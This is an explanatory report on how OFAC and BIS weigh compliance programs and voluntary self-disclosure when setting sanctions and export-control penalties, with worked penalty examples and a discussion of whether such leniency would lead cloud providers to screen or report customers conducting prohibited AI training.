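# Compliance programs and voluntary self-disclosure in sanctions enforcement, and their use for cloud providers and prohibited AI training

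## Sanctions, export controls and the idea of a reduced penalty

Economic sanctions legally restrict dealings with particular countries, organizations or people. Export controls restrict sending particular goods, software and technical knowledge abroad. The United States uses both against hostile governments, weapons programs and terrorist groups, and it leaves much of the daily work to private companies, such as banks that stop payments and manufacturers that refuse orders. Officials cannot watch every payment and shipment, so they offer a company that breaks the rules a lighter penalty, and possibly no prosecution, if it reports the violation itself. The company can also earn credit for a working compliance program, which includes the policies, staff, screening tools, audits and training it uses to try to prevent violations and find the ones it missed.

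### What the rules forbid, and who enforces them

The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the Treasury Department, administers most US sanctions. OFAC's *Economic Sanctions Enforcement Guidelines* (2009) describe the aim of sanctions as depriving a target of the use of its assets and shutting it out of the US financial system and trade with the United States. OFAC publishes lists of people and companies that Americans may not deal with, freezes the listed parties' property where US law reaches it, and forbids most business with a few whole countries. The rules also reach some foreign companies. According to Greenberg Traurig's *OFAC Crystalizes Its Expectations for Economic Sanctions Compliance Programs*, a bank outside the United States that handles payments from a sanctioned country can face an enforcement action if the payments are in dollars or pass through the US financial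 system. OFAC has only civil powers, so it can investigate and fine but not prosecute.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses, under the Export Administration Regulations. Whether an exporter needs BIS's written permission, called a license, depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the use. The controls still apply after an item leaves the United States, so a sale from one foreign country to another, or between two companies in the same foreign country, may need its own license. Advanced AI chips are among the controlled items. A company that breaks these rules risks a fine, but *Part 764* of the regulations, which covers enforcement, also allows for an order denying export privileges. For a company that depends on foreign sales or American parts, such an order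 could easily do more damage than the fine.

The Justice Department's National Security Division (NSD) handles criminal violations of the main sanctions and export-control statutes. According to the law firm Steptoe, the NSD confirmed in March 2026 that it will generally decline to prosecute a company that reports its own crime, cooperates fully and repairs the damage, absent aggravating circumstances. The NSD wants companies to send these reports to it directly. Reporting only to BIS does not protect a company from prosecution, because BIS can refer the matter to the Justice Department, where prosecutors decide for themselves how much credit to give the disclosure.

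### Liability without fault, and liability for willfulness

A company can break sanctions law without knowing it. Most sanctions programs rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, whose *Penalties* section in the United States Code (2023) makes it unlawful to violate, or cause a violation of, any order or regulation issued under the act. The civil penalty applies to anyone who does so, with no requirement of intent or even carelessness. Lawyers call this strict liability, and Greenberg Traurig conclude from it that every company with international business needs a compliance program. If a manufacturer sells pumps to a distributor without realizing that a sanctioned person owns the distributor outright, the manufacturer has violated the sanctions, and OFAC may fine it up to $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater (these are the statutory figures,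 before adjustment for inflation).

OFAC does not have to fine a violator that much, or at all. Officials consider fault when they decide how to respond, so an honest mistake by a careful company may lead only to a warning letter or to no action. This discretion makes a bargain possible. Under strict liability, a company's care is not a defense and can help it only by reducing the penalty. If liability depended on fault, a careful company would often have a complete defense and would not need leniency.

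Criminal liability is different because the government must show, under both the sanctions statute and the export-control regulations, that the defendant acted willfully. An individual then faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. "Willfully" means roughly that the person knew the conduct was unlawful, even if they could not have named the regulation. Arent Fox's *ITAR Criminal Violations* describes the case of Brian Keith Bishop, a State Department officer who tried to ship small-arms ammunition from Alabama to Jordan with household effects when taking up a new post. The appeals court upheld his conviction under the Arms Export Control Act, holding, as seven other federal appeals courts had, that general knowledge of illegality is enough.

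### What it means to know

Knowledge is a third standard, between strict liability and willfulness, and it matters more than either for cloud providers (companies that rent out computing power over a network). Many export rules apply only to a party that knows a certain fact. For example, some rules require a license only when the exporter has knowledge of a forbidden use or user. Strict liability is of limited help to the government in these cases, because an exporter without that knowledge had no duty to get a license and so did not violate the requirement.

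BIS defines knowledge of a circumstance broadly, to include both positive knowledge that it exists or is substantially certain to occur and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence." Officials may infer that awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded known facts or willfully avoided learning them. NYU's Compliance & Enforcement blog stresses that awareness of a high probability is an equal alternative to actual knowledge and does not earn a lesser penalty.

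The definition of "knowledge" doesn't specify what percentage counts as a "high probability." In 2004 BIS proposed replacing that phrase with "more likely than not" and adding a "reasonable person" standard, in a notice titled *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004). The change would have given companies a threshold closer to a number. It would also have made it harder for them to plead ignorance, since they would have been judged partly on what a sensible exporter should have concluded. The current definition still uses "high probability."

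A company's duty to investigate depends on what comes to its attention. Under BIS's guidance on knowing one's customer, an exporter may take the customer's word if nothing looks wrong, unless a rule expressly requires more. Once "red flags" appear in the information the company receives, it must inquire into the end use, the end user or the final destination. For example, a three-month-old trading company might ask a data-center operator for several thousand AI chips for a year and refuse to name its owners. If the operator signs the contract without inquiring further, it cannot safely plead ignorance, even if it does not know who is behind the order.

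The regulations also forbid anyone to use, sell, transfer, finance or service an item while knowing that an export violation has occurred or is about to occur in connection with it. An operator that discovers that its chips reached it unlawfully therefore needs permission from BIS to keep using them, even if it was innocent when it bought them, and asking for permission means telling BIS about the violation. A company might therefore prefer not to find out. The National Law Review reports that BIS has warned companies that they cannot escape the decision whether to disclose by "self-blinding", or choosing not to investigate. The warning has some force against a company that ignored red flags, but less against one that never built the systems that would have raised them. This is a large part of the reason for rewarding compliance programs.

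### What a reduced penalty is supposed to buy

In 2009, OFAC explained why it offers leniency for voluntary self-disclosure, after several trade associations asked it to widen its definition of the term. A voluntary self-disclosure is a company's report of its own apparent violation, made before the agency learns of it and without a legal duty to make it. Under OFAC's rules, a bank that blocks or rejects a suspicious payment must report it. The associations wanted a company that disclosed such a payment in good faith to receive credit even if its bank also had to report it. OFAC refused. It wrote that leniency was meant to encourage notice of violations "of which OFAC would not otherwise have learned", and that there was no need to reward a second report when the bank's was coming anyway. If the bank failed to report, the company's disclosure would count.

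Every penalty reduction weakens deterrence a little, because a company that expects leniency has less to fear from breaking the rules. OFAC accepts this only when it gets something it could not have had without the reduction. That can be any of three different things, and an incentive that works for one may do nothing for the others.

Compliance programs are meant to prevent violations. OFAC's (2019) framework sets out what it regards as the essential components of such a program: management commitment, risk assessment, internal controls, testing and auditing, and training. It also describes how OFAC may weigh them when it settles a case. A company pays for its program years before any violation, and gets a reduced penalty only if a violation happens anyway and OFAC acts on it. If the program worked perfectly, the company would avoid penalties altogether and never need the reduction. The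 reduction therefore matters mainly to companies that expect to make some mistakes however hard they try, which probably includes most large ones.

After a violation, a company can voluntarily disclose it to the government. According to OFAC's disclosure page, a qualifying report can halve the base amount of a proposed penalty, which is the figure the agency starts from. Since February 2026, companies have been able to file through an online portal, which OFAC introduced in *Launch of Voluntary Self-Disclosure Portal* (2026). In its 2009 rule, OFAC estimated that about 125 people and companies a year would make disclosures. A violation that no one has noticed may never lead to a penalty, so a company that reports one exchanges a chance of a large penalty for the near certainty of some dealings with the government, even if these end in no more than a letter. BIS does not treat the failure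 to disclose as a separate violation unless another rule requires disclosure, but it can later count a deliberate decision not to disclose against the company.

A third-party report is a report that someone else, such as a customer, may have broken the law. Under the export regulations, a person who learns of a violation "may notify" BIS, and this provision is expressly excluded from the reporting requirements whose breach is itself an offense. A third-party report does not count as a self-disclosure by the company it concerns. Similarly, OFAC gives an employer no self-disclosure credit when an employee reports it without senior management's authority.

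Reduced penalties may not encourage companies to report others, because the informant may have no penalty to reduce. Suppose a cloud provider suspects one of its customers. If the provider broke the law by serving that customer, reporting the customer also means confessing, so a reduced penalty has some value, but so does staying silent. If the provider did nothing wrong, the report can at most count in its favor in a future case that may never arise, and the provider risks losing the customer. A rule that encourages confessions well could therefore produce very few reports about customers. Evidence that reduced penalties encourage self-disclosure does not by itself show that they would encourage reports about others.

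### Prohibited AI training

Training an AI model means adjusting its internal numbers by running large amounts of data through it on specialized chips. Training the most capable models takes thousands of chips working together for weeks or months, and a developer that does not own them has to rent them. Prohibited AI training is training that breaks a law or an agreement because of who trains the model, how much computing power is used, or the lack of a required license.

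Existing law supplies one example. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that since November 2023 exporters have needed a license to supply advanced chips to subsidiaries of Chinese-headquartered companies, even outside China. Renting the same chips in a third country seemed to avoid this requirement. An interim final rule of November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a license when an exporter knows that chips will go to a data center that provides significant computing power to such companies. A data center that later takes on such companies as customers also needs a license. BIS (2026) presented the rule as bringing remote access into line with the existing controls on physical shipment. Suppose that a company headquartered in Shanghai rents a large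 cluster in a third country and trains a model on it, and that the operator knows who the customer is and has no license.

The rule controls where chips go and whom they serve. It does not ban training itself, though BIS lists training advanced models among the uses it wants to prevent. The exporter or the data center must obtain the license, not the company doing the training. This duty depends on knowledge, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes is judged at the time of the transaction. An operator that reports its customer is therefore also reporting its own conduct if it had this duty.

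The other example is hypothetical. Suppose that a group of countries agreed by treaty that no one may train a model with more than a fixed amount of computation, and that a developer in one of those countries rented enough chips to exceed the limit. The developer might be a respectable domestic company with transparent ownership. Checking passports or corporate records would not reveal the breach, which would depend on what the chips were doing and for how long. If the developer split the work among several providers, any one of them might not see a run above the limit. A provider that rented out its chips in good faith might also have broken no rule, and so have nothing to disclose, depending on how each country wrote the treaty into its own law.

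There are thus at least two questions: whether reduced penalties would lead cloud providers to screen their customers, and whether they would lead providers to report the customers they suspect. The answers may differ, and several kinds of evidence bear on them. The agencies' published rules set out what a company must do to earn a reduced penalty, but not whether the offer changes what companies do. Economic models show when a company that weighs its costs would accept the offer, and experiments and field studies test whether real people and firms behave that way. Settled cases show how much companies paid when they disclosed violations and when they did not, but only for violations that the authorities eventually learned about. For reports about customers, the closest precedent is the record of banks and online platforms, which have made very large numbers of such reports for years, mostly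 because the law requires it.

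## How OFAC counts a compliance program and a disclosure when it sets a penalty

OFAC specifies how much a voluntary self-disclosure lowers the starting penalty, so a company can work out the reduction, within limits, before it reports its own violation. OFAC also takes a compliance program into account but doesn't specify by how much, even for a company that has spent years on screening and training. Both rules come from the 2009 Enforcement Guidelines, whose current text is an appendix in *Reporting, Procedures and Penalties Regulations* (1997) on the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

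### From a closed file to a criminal referral

OFAC can respond to an apparent violation in several ways, most of which carry no fine. It can ask for more information, by subpoena if necessary. If the evidence is too weak or the conduct too minor, it takes no action, and it generally tells the company so if the company knew of the investigation. It sends a cautionary letter when a penalty seems unwarranted but the company does not appear to be taking enough care, or when similar conduct could break the law in other circumstances. OFAC does not decide in such a letter whether a violation occurred. If it decides that one did but does not impose a fine, it can formally record the breach in a "Finding of Violation".

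A civil penalty is more severe than any of these. OFAC can also refer a case for criminal investigation and still impose its own penalty, and it can revoke a company's licenses or order the company to stop what it is doing.

When OFAC reviews a company's record, it generally looks back five years and counts cautionary letters as well as penalties. A company that discloses an honest mistake and gets only a letter may therefore find OFAC a little less lenient the next time.

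### The General Factors and the egregious case

OFAC chooses among these outcomes by weighing eleven "General Factors", lettered A to K, and it also uses them to set the amount of any penalty. Factor A is willfulness or recklessness. OFAC considers whether the company knew that it was breaking the law, ignored warning signs, hid its conduct or repeated it. A manager may know about a sale without knowing that it is illegal, so OFAC considers awareness of the conduct separately, as Factor B. Under this factor it also asks whether the company arranged its business so that managers would not find out.

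Factor C is harm to the sanctions program, which covers how much the sanctioned party gained and whether OFAC would probably have licensed the deal if the company had asked. Factor D covers the company's size, sophistication, volume of business and past record. The next three factors are the compliance program at the time of the violation (E), the steps the company took afterwards (F) and its cooperation with OFAC (G). The last four are the timing of the violation, action by other agencies, the effect on future compliance, and anything else OFAC finds relevant. Timing can help a company that violated new sanctions just after they took effect.

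The list has no points system. OFAC can treat each factor as a reason to raise the penalty or to lower it.

OFAC also uses the factors to decide whether a case is "egregious", meaning a "particularly serious violation of the law calling for a strong enforcement response". The Director or Deputy Director must make that finding. They generally give substantial weight to Factors A to D, with the most weight on willfulness and awareness.

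Factor E, the compliance program, is not one of those four, but a program can still affect the finding through Factor B. If senior managers did not know about a violation, OFAC asks whether they had oversight in place to detect one or had neglected the subject. A program can also count against a company here. If screening software flags a buyer and the sales team ships anyway, the company has a warning on file that a competitor without the software never received. OFAC reduces this disadvantage by asking what a company should have known with reasonable diligence, but it is easier to prove that someone ignored an alert than that they should have had one.

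### The four base penalties

Once OFAC decides to impose a civil penalty, it calculates a base amount according to whether the case is egregious and whether the company voluntarily disclosed it. This gives four combinations, and the legal maximum caps the base amount in each. For most sanctions programs, that maximum is the greater of a fixed figure and twice the value of the transaction. Inflation adjustments have raised the fixed figure from the original $250,000, most recently when OFAC (2025) raised it from $368,136 to $377,700.

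If a manufacturer makes ten sales of $500,000 each to a company that a sanctioned person owns, the maximum penalty for each sale is the greater of $377,700 and twice the sale's value. Twice the value is $1 million, so the maximum is $10 million in all.

| | The company disclosed | OFAC learned some other way |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | Half the transaction value, up to $188,850 per violation. Ten sales: $1,888,500 | An amount from a schedule, up to $377,700 per violation. Ten sales: $3,777,000 |
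| Egregious | Half the statutory maximum. Ten sales: $5,000,000 | The full statutory maximum. Ten sales: $10,000,000 |

In the top left cell, half of each sale would be $250,000, but the cap reduces it to $188,850. In the top right cell, the schedule's maximum of $377,700 applies to every transaction of $200,000 or more.

Disclosure halves the base penalty in both rows of this example, but a finding of egregiousness makes a bigger difference. A manufacturer that discloses an egregious violation starts at $5 million, while one that does not disclose an ordinary violation starts at less than $3.8 million. The gap grows with the size of the transaction because the statutory maximum rises with it and the caps in the top row do not. For a single undisclosed sale of $10 million, the base penalty is $377,700 if the case is ordinary and $20 million if it is egregious. For a company with a few very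 large contracts, how OFAC judges its state of mind therefore matters much more than the discount for disclosure.

For smaller transactions, disclosure cuts the base penalty by more than half. If a company doesn't disclose a violation, the base penalty is $1,000 for a transaction under $1,000 and $10,000 for one between $1,000 and $10,000. The schedule then rises through steps of $25,000, $50,000, $100,000 and $200,000 to its maximum. If the company discloses, the base penalty is half the transaction's actual value. An ordinary $5,000 sale therefore starts at $10,000 if OFAC discovers it and $2,500 if the company reports it, a reduction of 75 percent. The 50 percent reduction that OFAC advertises on its disclosure page is close to the smallest a company gets in an ordinary case.

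The number of violations also affects the penalty. If the manufacturer had sold the same $5 million of goods in a hundred sales of $50,000, the base penalty in an ordinary case would be $10 million without disclosure and $2.5 million with it. A business that takes many modest payments from the same forbidden customer has more to gain from disclosing than one that signs a single large contract. When valuing each of a company's many transactions would take too much work, OFAC may estimate the total.

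### What counts as a voluntary self-disclosure

To reach the left-hand column, a company must report a violation to OFAC before, or at the same time as, OFAC or any other federal, state or local agency discovers it or a "substantially similar" one. Violations are substantially similar if they belong to the same series or pattern of conduct. If customs officers find one illegal shipment, the exporter can no longer earn disclosure credit for nine others in the same series, though telling OFAC about them would count as cooperation.

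Several kinds of notice do not qualify even if they reach OFAC in time:

- A third party had to report the same or a substantially similar violation, because it blocked or rejected a transaction, and did report it.
- The disclosure contains false or misleading information.
- It leaves out something material, even after the company has supplemented it.
- A federal or state agency suggested or ordered it.
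- An employee made it without the authority of the company's senior management.
- The company was answering a subpoena or other inquiry from OFAC, or applying for a license.

When a third party is legally required to report a violation and does so, the company loses its credit for self-disclosure, even if its own notice arrives first and even if it did not know the third party would report. As the definition is worded, a tip that no law requires removes the credit only if it reaches the government before the company's notice does.

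Compulsory reports usually come from banks, but any US person that rejects a transaction because it would violate sanctions must report the rejection to OFAC. The eCFR text defines "transaction" to include sales and purchases of goods or services, so an American cloud provider that turns away an order for this reason must report it. The fine for filing late is small, at up to $3,550 in the first 30 days and up to $7,104 after that. The duty to report rejections doesn't apply when a provider fails to notice that an order is prohibited and so doesn't reject it.

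OFAC may treat a disclosure made only to another agency as a voluntary self-disclosure, but it decides case by case. According to WilmerHale's *OFAC Issues Final Rule on Economic Sanctions Enforcement Guidelines*, a company that notifies OFAC at the same time as the other agency qualifies if it meets the rest of the definition. Sending both notices on the same day is therefore safer than relying on OFAC's discretion.

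### From the base to the final figure

OFAC then adjusts the base penalty for the General Factors, but it gives percentages for only two adjustments. Substantial cooperation by a company that did not make a qualifying disclosure generally reduces the base by 25 to 40 percent. A first violation, meaning the company received no penalty notice or Finding of Violation in the previous five years, generally reduces it by up to 25 percent. A company that did disclose may also get credit for substantial cooperation, but OFAC does not say how much.

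These adjustments narrow the advantage of disclosing. Suppose the manufacturer's case is not egregious, and OFAC found the ten sales without a disclosure. The manufacturer cooperates and has a clean record. If OFAC subtracts 25 percent of the base penalty for cooperation and 25 percent for a first violation, the penalty is $1,888,500, the same as the base penalty for a company that disclosed. With the full 40 percent for cooperation, it is $1,321,950. A company that disclosed and got 25 percent off for a first violation would owe slightly more, $1,416,375, before any further credit.

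OFAC can easily prevent that result by rewarding the cooperation that usually comes with a disclosure, and it probably does so in most cases. But it doesn't have to give that extra reward, and it might never have found out about the violation if the company had stayed silent. The incentive to disclose is therefore smaller than it appears in the table, at least for a company with a clean record and good lawyers.

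Before it sets a final penalty, OFAC sends the company a "Pre-Penalty Notice" that sets out the alleged violations, the base category, the factors it relied on most and the proposed amount. The company can contest the notice in writing and submit evidence. If OFAC then wants to raise the amount by more than 10 percent or add violations, it must send a revised notice. The two sides can also settle at any stage, usually on the same principles OFAC uses to set a penalty. A settlement is not a final determination that the company broke the law.

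A compliance program's effect on the penalty depends on how OFAC judges the program, since no stage of this calculation assigns it a separate percentage. In 2019, OFAC explained what it looks for.

### The 2019 Framework

OFAC published *A Framework for OFAC Compliance Commitments* in May 2019. It is short and fairly general, and most of it describes how a company should organize compliance work under each of the framework's five essential components.

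Management commitment means that senior managers approve and fund the program. They should give the compliance team enough authority to control the company's sanctions risk, adequate people and software, and a direct reporting line to senior management. OFAC also looks for a dedicated sanctions officer, who may hold another compliance post, and a way for employees to report misconduct without fear of reprisal.

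For the risk assessment, a company reviews its customers, suppliers, intermediaries, products and locations to find where it might deal with a sanctioned party. OFAC recommends giving each customer a risk rating at sign-up, based on what the customer reports and the company's own research, and using that rating to decide how closely to check the customer later. OFAC singles out mergers and acquisitions as a recurring source of sanctions problems and wants the buyer to look for such problems before and after the deal closes.

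Internal controls are the written procedures and tools that staff use to spot a suspect transaction, stop it, refer it to senior staff and keep a record. The procedures should be easy to follow and match the company's daily operations. A company that uses screening software should set it up to fit its own risks and test it routinely. The company also has to keep up with OFAC, which can add names to its lists or change its rules at short notice.

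Auditors should be independent of the activities they check and should answer to senior management, and a bad audit result should lead to immediate action. Employees should be trained at least once a year, and the training should fit their jobs and include an assessment of what they learned. Those in high-risk jobs should get more training.

OFAC added a list of ten root causes it had found for past violations. Several are mistakes about how far US law reaches. Some companies had no formal program, or wrongly decided that the rules did not apply to them. American head offices approved or referred deals that their foreign branches made with sanctioned countries. Foreign companies bought American goods and resold them to prohibited destinations, or sent payments for forbidden business through US banks.

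Other violations had more mundane causes, such as screening software that missed updates to the sanctions lists or did not recognize "Habana" as Havana. Companies failed to find out who owned their customers or where those customers were. Compliance staff in scattered offices interpreted the rules differently and had no formal way to escalate difficult cases. OFAC also warned about unusual payment and commercial practices, which companies had used to conceal prohibited dealings. It warned about individual managers as well. In some cases, managers at foreign subsidiaries hid their dealings from an American parent that had a full compliance program.

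The Framework affects a penalty in four ways. Under Factor E, OFAC may reduce the penalty if the company had an effective program when the violation occurred. Under Factor F, OFAC may reduce it further if the program led the company to fix what went wrong. OFAC may also consider an effective program, "in appropriate cases", when it decides whether a case is egregious. When OFAC settles with a company, it uses the Framework to decide which program elements the company must promise to adopt.

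A compliance program could reduce the penalty most by persuading OFAC that the violations were not egregious. In the manufacturer's undisclosed case, that would lower the base penalty from $10 million to $3,777,000, a reduction of 62 percent. That is more than the company could have saved by disclosing an egregious case. But OFAC has said only that it may consider the program, and it still gives the most weight to willfulness and awareness. A company therefore cannot calculate this reduction in advance, as it can the disclosure discount.

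OFAC wrote in the Framework that its regulations "do not require a formal" compliance program, and Cleary Gottlieb's *New OFAC Guidance On Compliance Programs* (2019) stressed that the Framework is not a regulatory requirement and prescribes no specific controls. A company that has no program and never deals with a sanctioned party has done nothing wrong. If it does commit a violation, OFAC may treat the missing program as an aggravating factor, which it reported having done frequently.

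OFAC gives favorable treatment only to compliance programs that were effective at the time of the violation, so written policies that no one enforces or audits do not qualify. Because the program failed to prevent the violation, the company has to show that its controls were sound in general and that this failure was an exception. There is no list of required controls, so a company cannot be sure beforehand that it has done enough.

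The commitments become binding on companies that settle. Morrison Foerster's *OFAC’s Framework for Sanctions Compliance and its Impact on Recent Enforcement Cases* reports that OFAC began publishing settlement agreements with compliance commitments in the autumn of 2018, several months before it published the Framework. So a company that has broken the rules may have to build a compliance program that is still optional for its competitors.

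### What changed in 2026

The Guidelines allow a company to send a brief first notice and follow it with a full report "within a reasonable period of time". On the page for its new disclosure portal, OFAC now says it generally expects the full report within 180 days of the first notice. OFAC estimates that the online form takes most people about 30 minutes. Filers provide names and contact details for the disclosing party and its representative, and can attach up to 15 supporting files. When OFAC launched the portal in February 2026, it promised to acknowledge submissions faster and communicate more clearly during the review.

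Because a company can lose all the credit if it is not the first to report a violation, it has good reason to file the short initial notice as soon as it suspects one and to investigate afterwards. Completing the full report within 180 days is then the harder part. A company with thousands of transactions in several countries may need most of that time just to find out what happened, and a report that remains materially incomplete does not qualify for the credit.

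In September 2026 OFAC issued the Sanctions Penalties Regulations, a new part 505 that relocates its existing rules without changing their substance. In the announcement reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *September 24, 2026* (2026), OFAC said it was consolidating existing information about enforcement procedures and penalties, which each sanctions program had until then repeated in its own regulations. A further rule, effective September 30, removed more than 100 duplicate subparts, according to *OFAC Overhauls Sanctions Rules, Expands Cuba and Iran Measures* (2026).

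Mr. Sanctions' *Burning Question* (2026), which the AI model Claude wrote, describes the new part 505 as mostly procedural: OFAC issues a Pre-Penalty Notice, the company has 30 days to respond, and OFAC then issues a Penalty Notice, which the company can challenge only in federal court. The maximum penalty is still $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction. Part 505 refers back to the Guidelines for the base penalties and the General Factors, so the calculation for the manufacturer's ten sales gives the same result as before.

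Britain has recently made disclosure less valuable. Its Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), part of the Treasury, used to take up to 50 percent off the penalty in cases it classed as "serious". In January 2026, OFSI (2026) announced that it would replace this with a single discount of at most 30 percent for disclosure and cooperation together, in all penalty cases. Many of the firms and trade groups it consulted warned that the cut would probably weaken the incentive to report. OFSI considered keeping the higher figure but decided penalties needed to remain a serious deterrent. A firm can get another 20 percent for settling and up to 20 percent for giving a full account early in the investigation. OFSI's *Financial sanctions enforcement and monetary penalties guidance* now includes all three discounts. OFSI applies each to the same baseline, so together they can reduce a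 penalty by 70 percent, but a firm that never disclosed anything can still get 40 of those 70 points. The maximum penalty is currently £1 million or half the value of the breach, whichever is greater. Ashurst notes that the government's plan to double both figures will need legislation.

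## How the Commerce Department treats disclosures by exporters, including reports about others

BIS used to set export penalties much as OFAC sets sanctions penalties, with a schedule of amounts, caps on ordinary cases and percentage reductions for some mitigating factors. It abolished all of these in September 2024. *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024) revised the disclosure rule, section 764.5 of the export regulations, and the Office of Export Enforcement's guidelines for settling civil cases. Disclosure still counts in a company's favor, but the company can no longer calculate the reduction in advance. If it finds a serious violation and does not disclose it, it now risks a higher penalty than before. A company can also earn credit by reporting someone else's violation.

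### A fast track and a full track

Commerce gives a company credit only if it reports before any US agency has both learned substantially the same information from another source and opened an inquiry into it. OFAC denies credit if an agency has already discovered the violation, even without an inquiry. Both require senior management to authorize the disclosure.

BIS handles minor and significant violations differently. A violation is minor or technical if it has no aggravating factors. Examples are a trivial error in an electronic export filing and the loss of records in a flood. A company can report such violations in a short email, list several in a spreadsheet and submit a whole quarter's worth at once. BIS generally replies within 60 days with a warning letter or a notice that it will take no action.

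A violation is significant if it involves at least one aggravating factor, such as willfulness, managers' awareness of the conduct or harm to national security. A company that is unsure should treat its violation as significant. A company with a significant violation notifies BIS as soon as possible and then has 180 days to submit a full account. BIS recommends reviewing the previous five years of exports. If the company meets the deadline, BIS treats everything in the account as disclosed on the date of the first notice, including violations the notice did not mention. BIS can extend the deadline but may ask the company to agree to suspend the statute of limitations in return. A company that submits its account late can lose some or all of its credit for disclosing.

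The account must identify everyone involved in the violation, foreign or domestic, with supporting documents such as invoices and correspondence. A company that discloses an illegal sale therefore also reports its customer. BIS then investigates and may take no action, send a warning letter, bring charges or refer the case to the Justice Department.

### Penalties based on the value of the sale

BIS still sorts cases by whether they are egregious and whether the company disclosed them, but the base penalty in an ordinary case now depends only on the transaction's value. The statutory maximum, which limits the penalty in every case, is about $374,000 per violation or twice the transaction's value, according to the Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*. Suppose the manufacturer in the OFAC example had made its ten sales of $500,000 without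 the necessary export licenses.

| | The company disclosed | BIS learned some other way |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | Up to half the transaction value. Ten sales: up to $2,500,000 | Up to the transaction value. Ten sales: up to $5,000,000 |
| Egregious | Up to half the statutory maximum. Ten sales: up to $5,000,000 | Up to the statutory maximum. Ten sales: up to $10,000,000 |

BIS made the change because the old caps had produced very small penalties for large deals. For an ordinary violation in a $100 million transaction, the base penalty was capped at $125,000 if the company disclosed it and $250,000 if it did not. Disclosure therefore saved at most $125,000, which might not have covered the cost of the internal investigation. The caps for the same transaction are now $50 million and $100 million, which makes disclosure far more valuable to a seller of AI chips, whose larger orders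 can reach that size.

These figures are only ceilings, so disclosure halves the maximum base penalty but not necessarily what a particular company pays. For example, BIS could set the base penalty at 40 percent of the transaction's value in an undisclosed case and at 50 percent in a disclosed one.

BIS then adjusts the base for aggravating and mitigating factors, and it has dropped the percentage ranges for these adjustments too. For example, the old guidelines allowed a reduction of up to 25 percent for a first violation. BIS explained that such ranges had led companies to make wrong assumptions about the reductions they were entitled to, and that no set of percentages could fit every combination of facts. The change lets BIS treat unusual cases sensibly, but it makes the reward harder to predict for a company deciding whether to disclose a violation. The guidelines also give no company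 a right to the terms another received.

BIS may impose a suspended denial order instead of a fine if a violation is too serious for a warning letter but neither egregious nor seriously harmful to national security. Under the order, the company keeps its export privileges as long as it meets conditions such as training its staff.

A compliance program can raise or lower a penalty, depending on whether it was adequate, whether it uncovered the problem and what the company did next. BIS no longer lets companies spend part of a suspended penalty on improving their programs, because it thinks they should be paying for these anyway. It has also dropped the five-year limit on its review of a company's past violations, so an old warning letter can now count against an exporter indefinitely. But if a company buys another business and takes reasonable steps to find, correct and disclose that business's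 earlier violations, BIS typically does not hold those violations against the buyer in later cases.

### The cost of staying silent

Under the old guidelines, a company that found a violation and didn't disclose it lost only the penalty reduction for disclosure. A note in the guidelines stated that failing to disclose was not concealment. In 2024, BIS deleted the note and made a firm's deliberate decision not to disclose a significant apparent violation an aggravating factor. NYU's Compliance & Enforcement blog quotes Matthew Axelrod, then the head of export enforcement, warning that companies that choose not to disclose "risk incurring concrete costs." BIS can now increase a company's penalty for deliberate nondisclosure, or bring charges where it might otherwise have sent a warning letter.

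The manufacturer's ordinary case shows how this could change a company's decision. Suppose BIS would impose the full $2.5 million after a disclosure and the full $5 million if it discovered the sales itself. A company that cared only about the expected fine would disclose if it thought the chance of discovery was above 50 percent. If BIS doubled the penalty for undisclosed violations to $10 million, the most the statute allows, the company would disclose at any chance above 25 percent. But a company that thought its violation was almost impossible to detect would still stay silent.

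The new factor applies only when a firm has uncovered a violation, so it does not apply to a competitor that never audits its exports. The threat probably works best on companies that already monitor themselves, and it could discourage others from starting to do so.

A drafting error makes it unclear how much weight a company's failure to disclose can carry. BIS inserted the new factor as Factor D, which moved the company's "individual characteristics" from D to E. But the passage on egregious cases still gives substantial weight to Factor D and labels it "individual characteristics". If the letter is correct, failure to disclose could help make a case egregious and so double the maximum base penalty for a large sale. The label suggests that BIS forgot to update the letter.

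### Credit for reporting someone else

In April 2023 BIS announced that it would reward companies for useful information about other people's violations. In BIS's summary of the policy, a tip that allows it to take enforcement action counts as "extraordinary cooperation" if the informant later gets into trouble itself. The 2024 guidelines include this credit under "exceptional cooperation", where BIS asks whether the company:

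- gave substantial assistance in another BIS investigation of someone else;
- made substantial voluntary efforts in the past to inform federal law enforcement about export violations, for example through tips that led to enforcement;
- previously disclosed information about others that led to enforcement action by BIS.

BIS added the last of these in 2024, expressly to encourage reports about others. Suppose a chip distributor turns down a suspicious order and reports the buyer, and BIS fines the buyer as a result. If the distributor ships something without a license three years later, it can ask BIS to take the earlier tip into account. The guidelines set no expiry date for this credit, but they don't specify its size. BIS weighs it with the other factors in the case, so the distributor cannot know in advance how much the tip will reduce its penalty.

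BIS's February 2024 *Settlement Agreement* with Cargosave, a small freight forwarder in Jamaica, New York, gives some idea of how BIS uses the credit. In 2016 Cargosave had twice arranged shipments of servers and network switches to Iran for an Iran-based exporter, without US authorization. The goods were together worth about $17,408, and the maximum fine was $356,579 per violation. Cargosave admitted the conduct. BIS suspended a two-year denial of its export privileges and required export-control training within twelve months, but did not impose a fine.

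According to the agreement, Cargosave helped investigators with its own case, which led to two seizures of goods, and later assisted in a separate investigation of a third party. In *Forwarder Penalty for Export Violations Eased for Informing on Another Company*, the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg attributes the lack of a fine to both kinds of help and concludes that BIS appears to have applied its 2023 policy.

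That reading is plausible, but the agreement does not mention the policy or specify how much the help against the third party counted. Cargosave had also eventually disclosed its own conduct, and since 2022 BIS had been willing to settle less serious cases without a fine. The sum at stake was probably small, since under the guidelines that BIS adopted seven months later, the base penalty in an ordinary case of this size could not exceed $17,408. Cargosave was already dealing with investigators over its own shipments when it helped with the other case. The settlement therefore shows that a company in trouble may benefit from informing on another, but it is much weaker evidence that a company with nothing to confess would report a customer to earn credit for future use.

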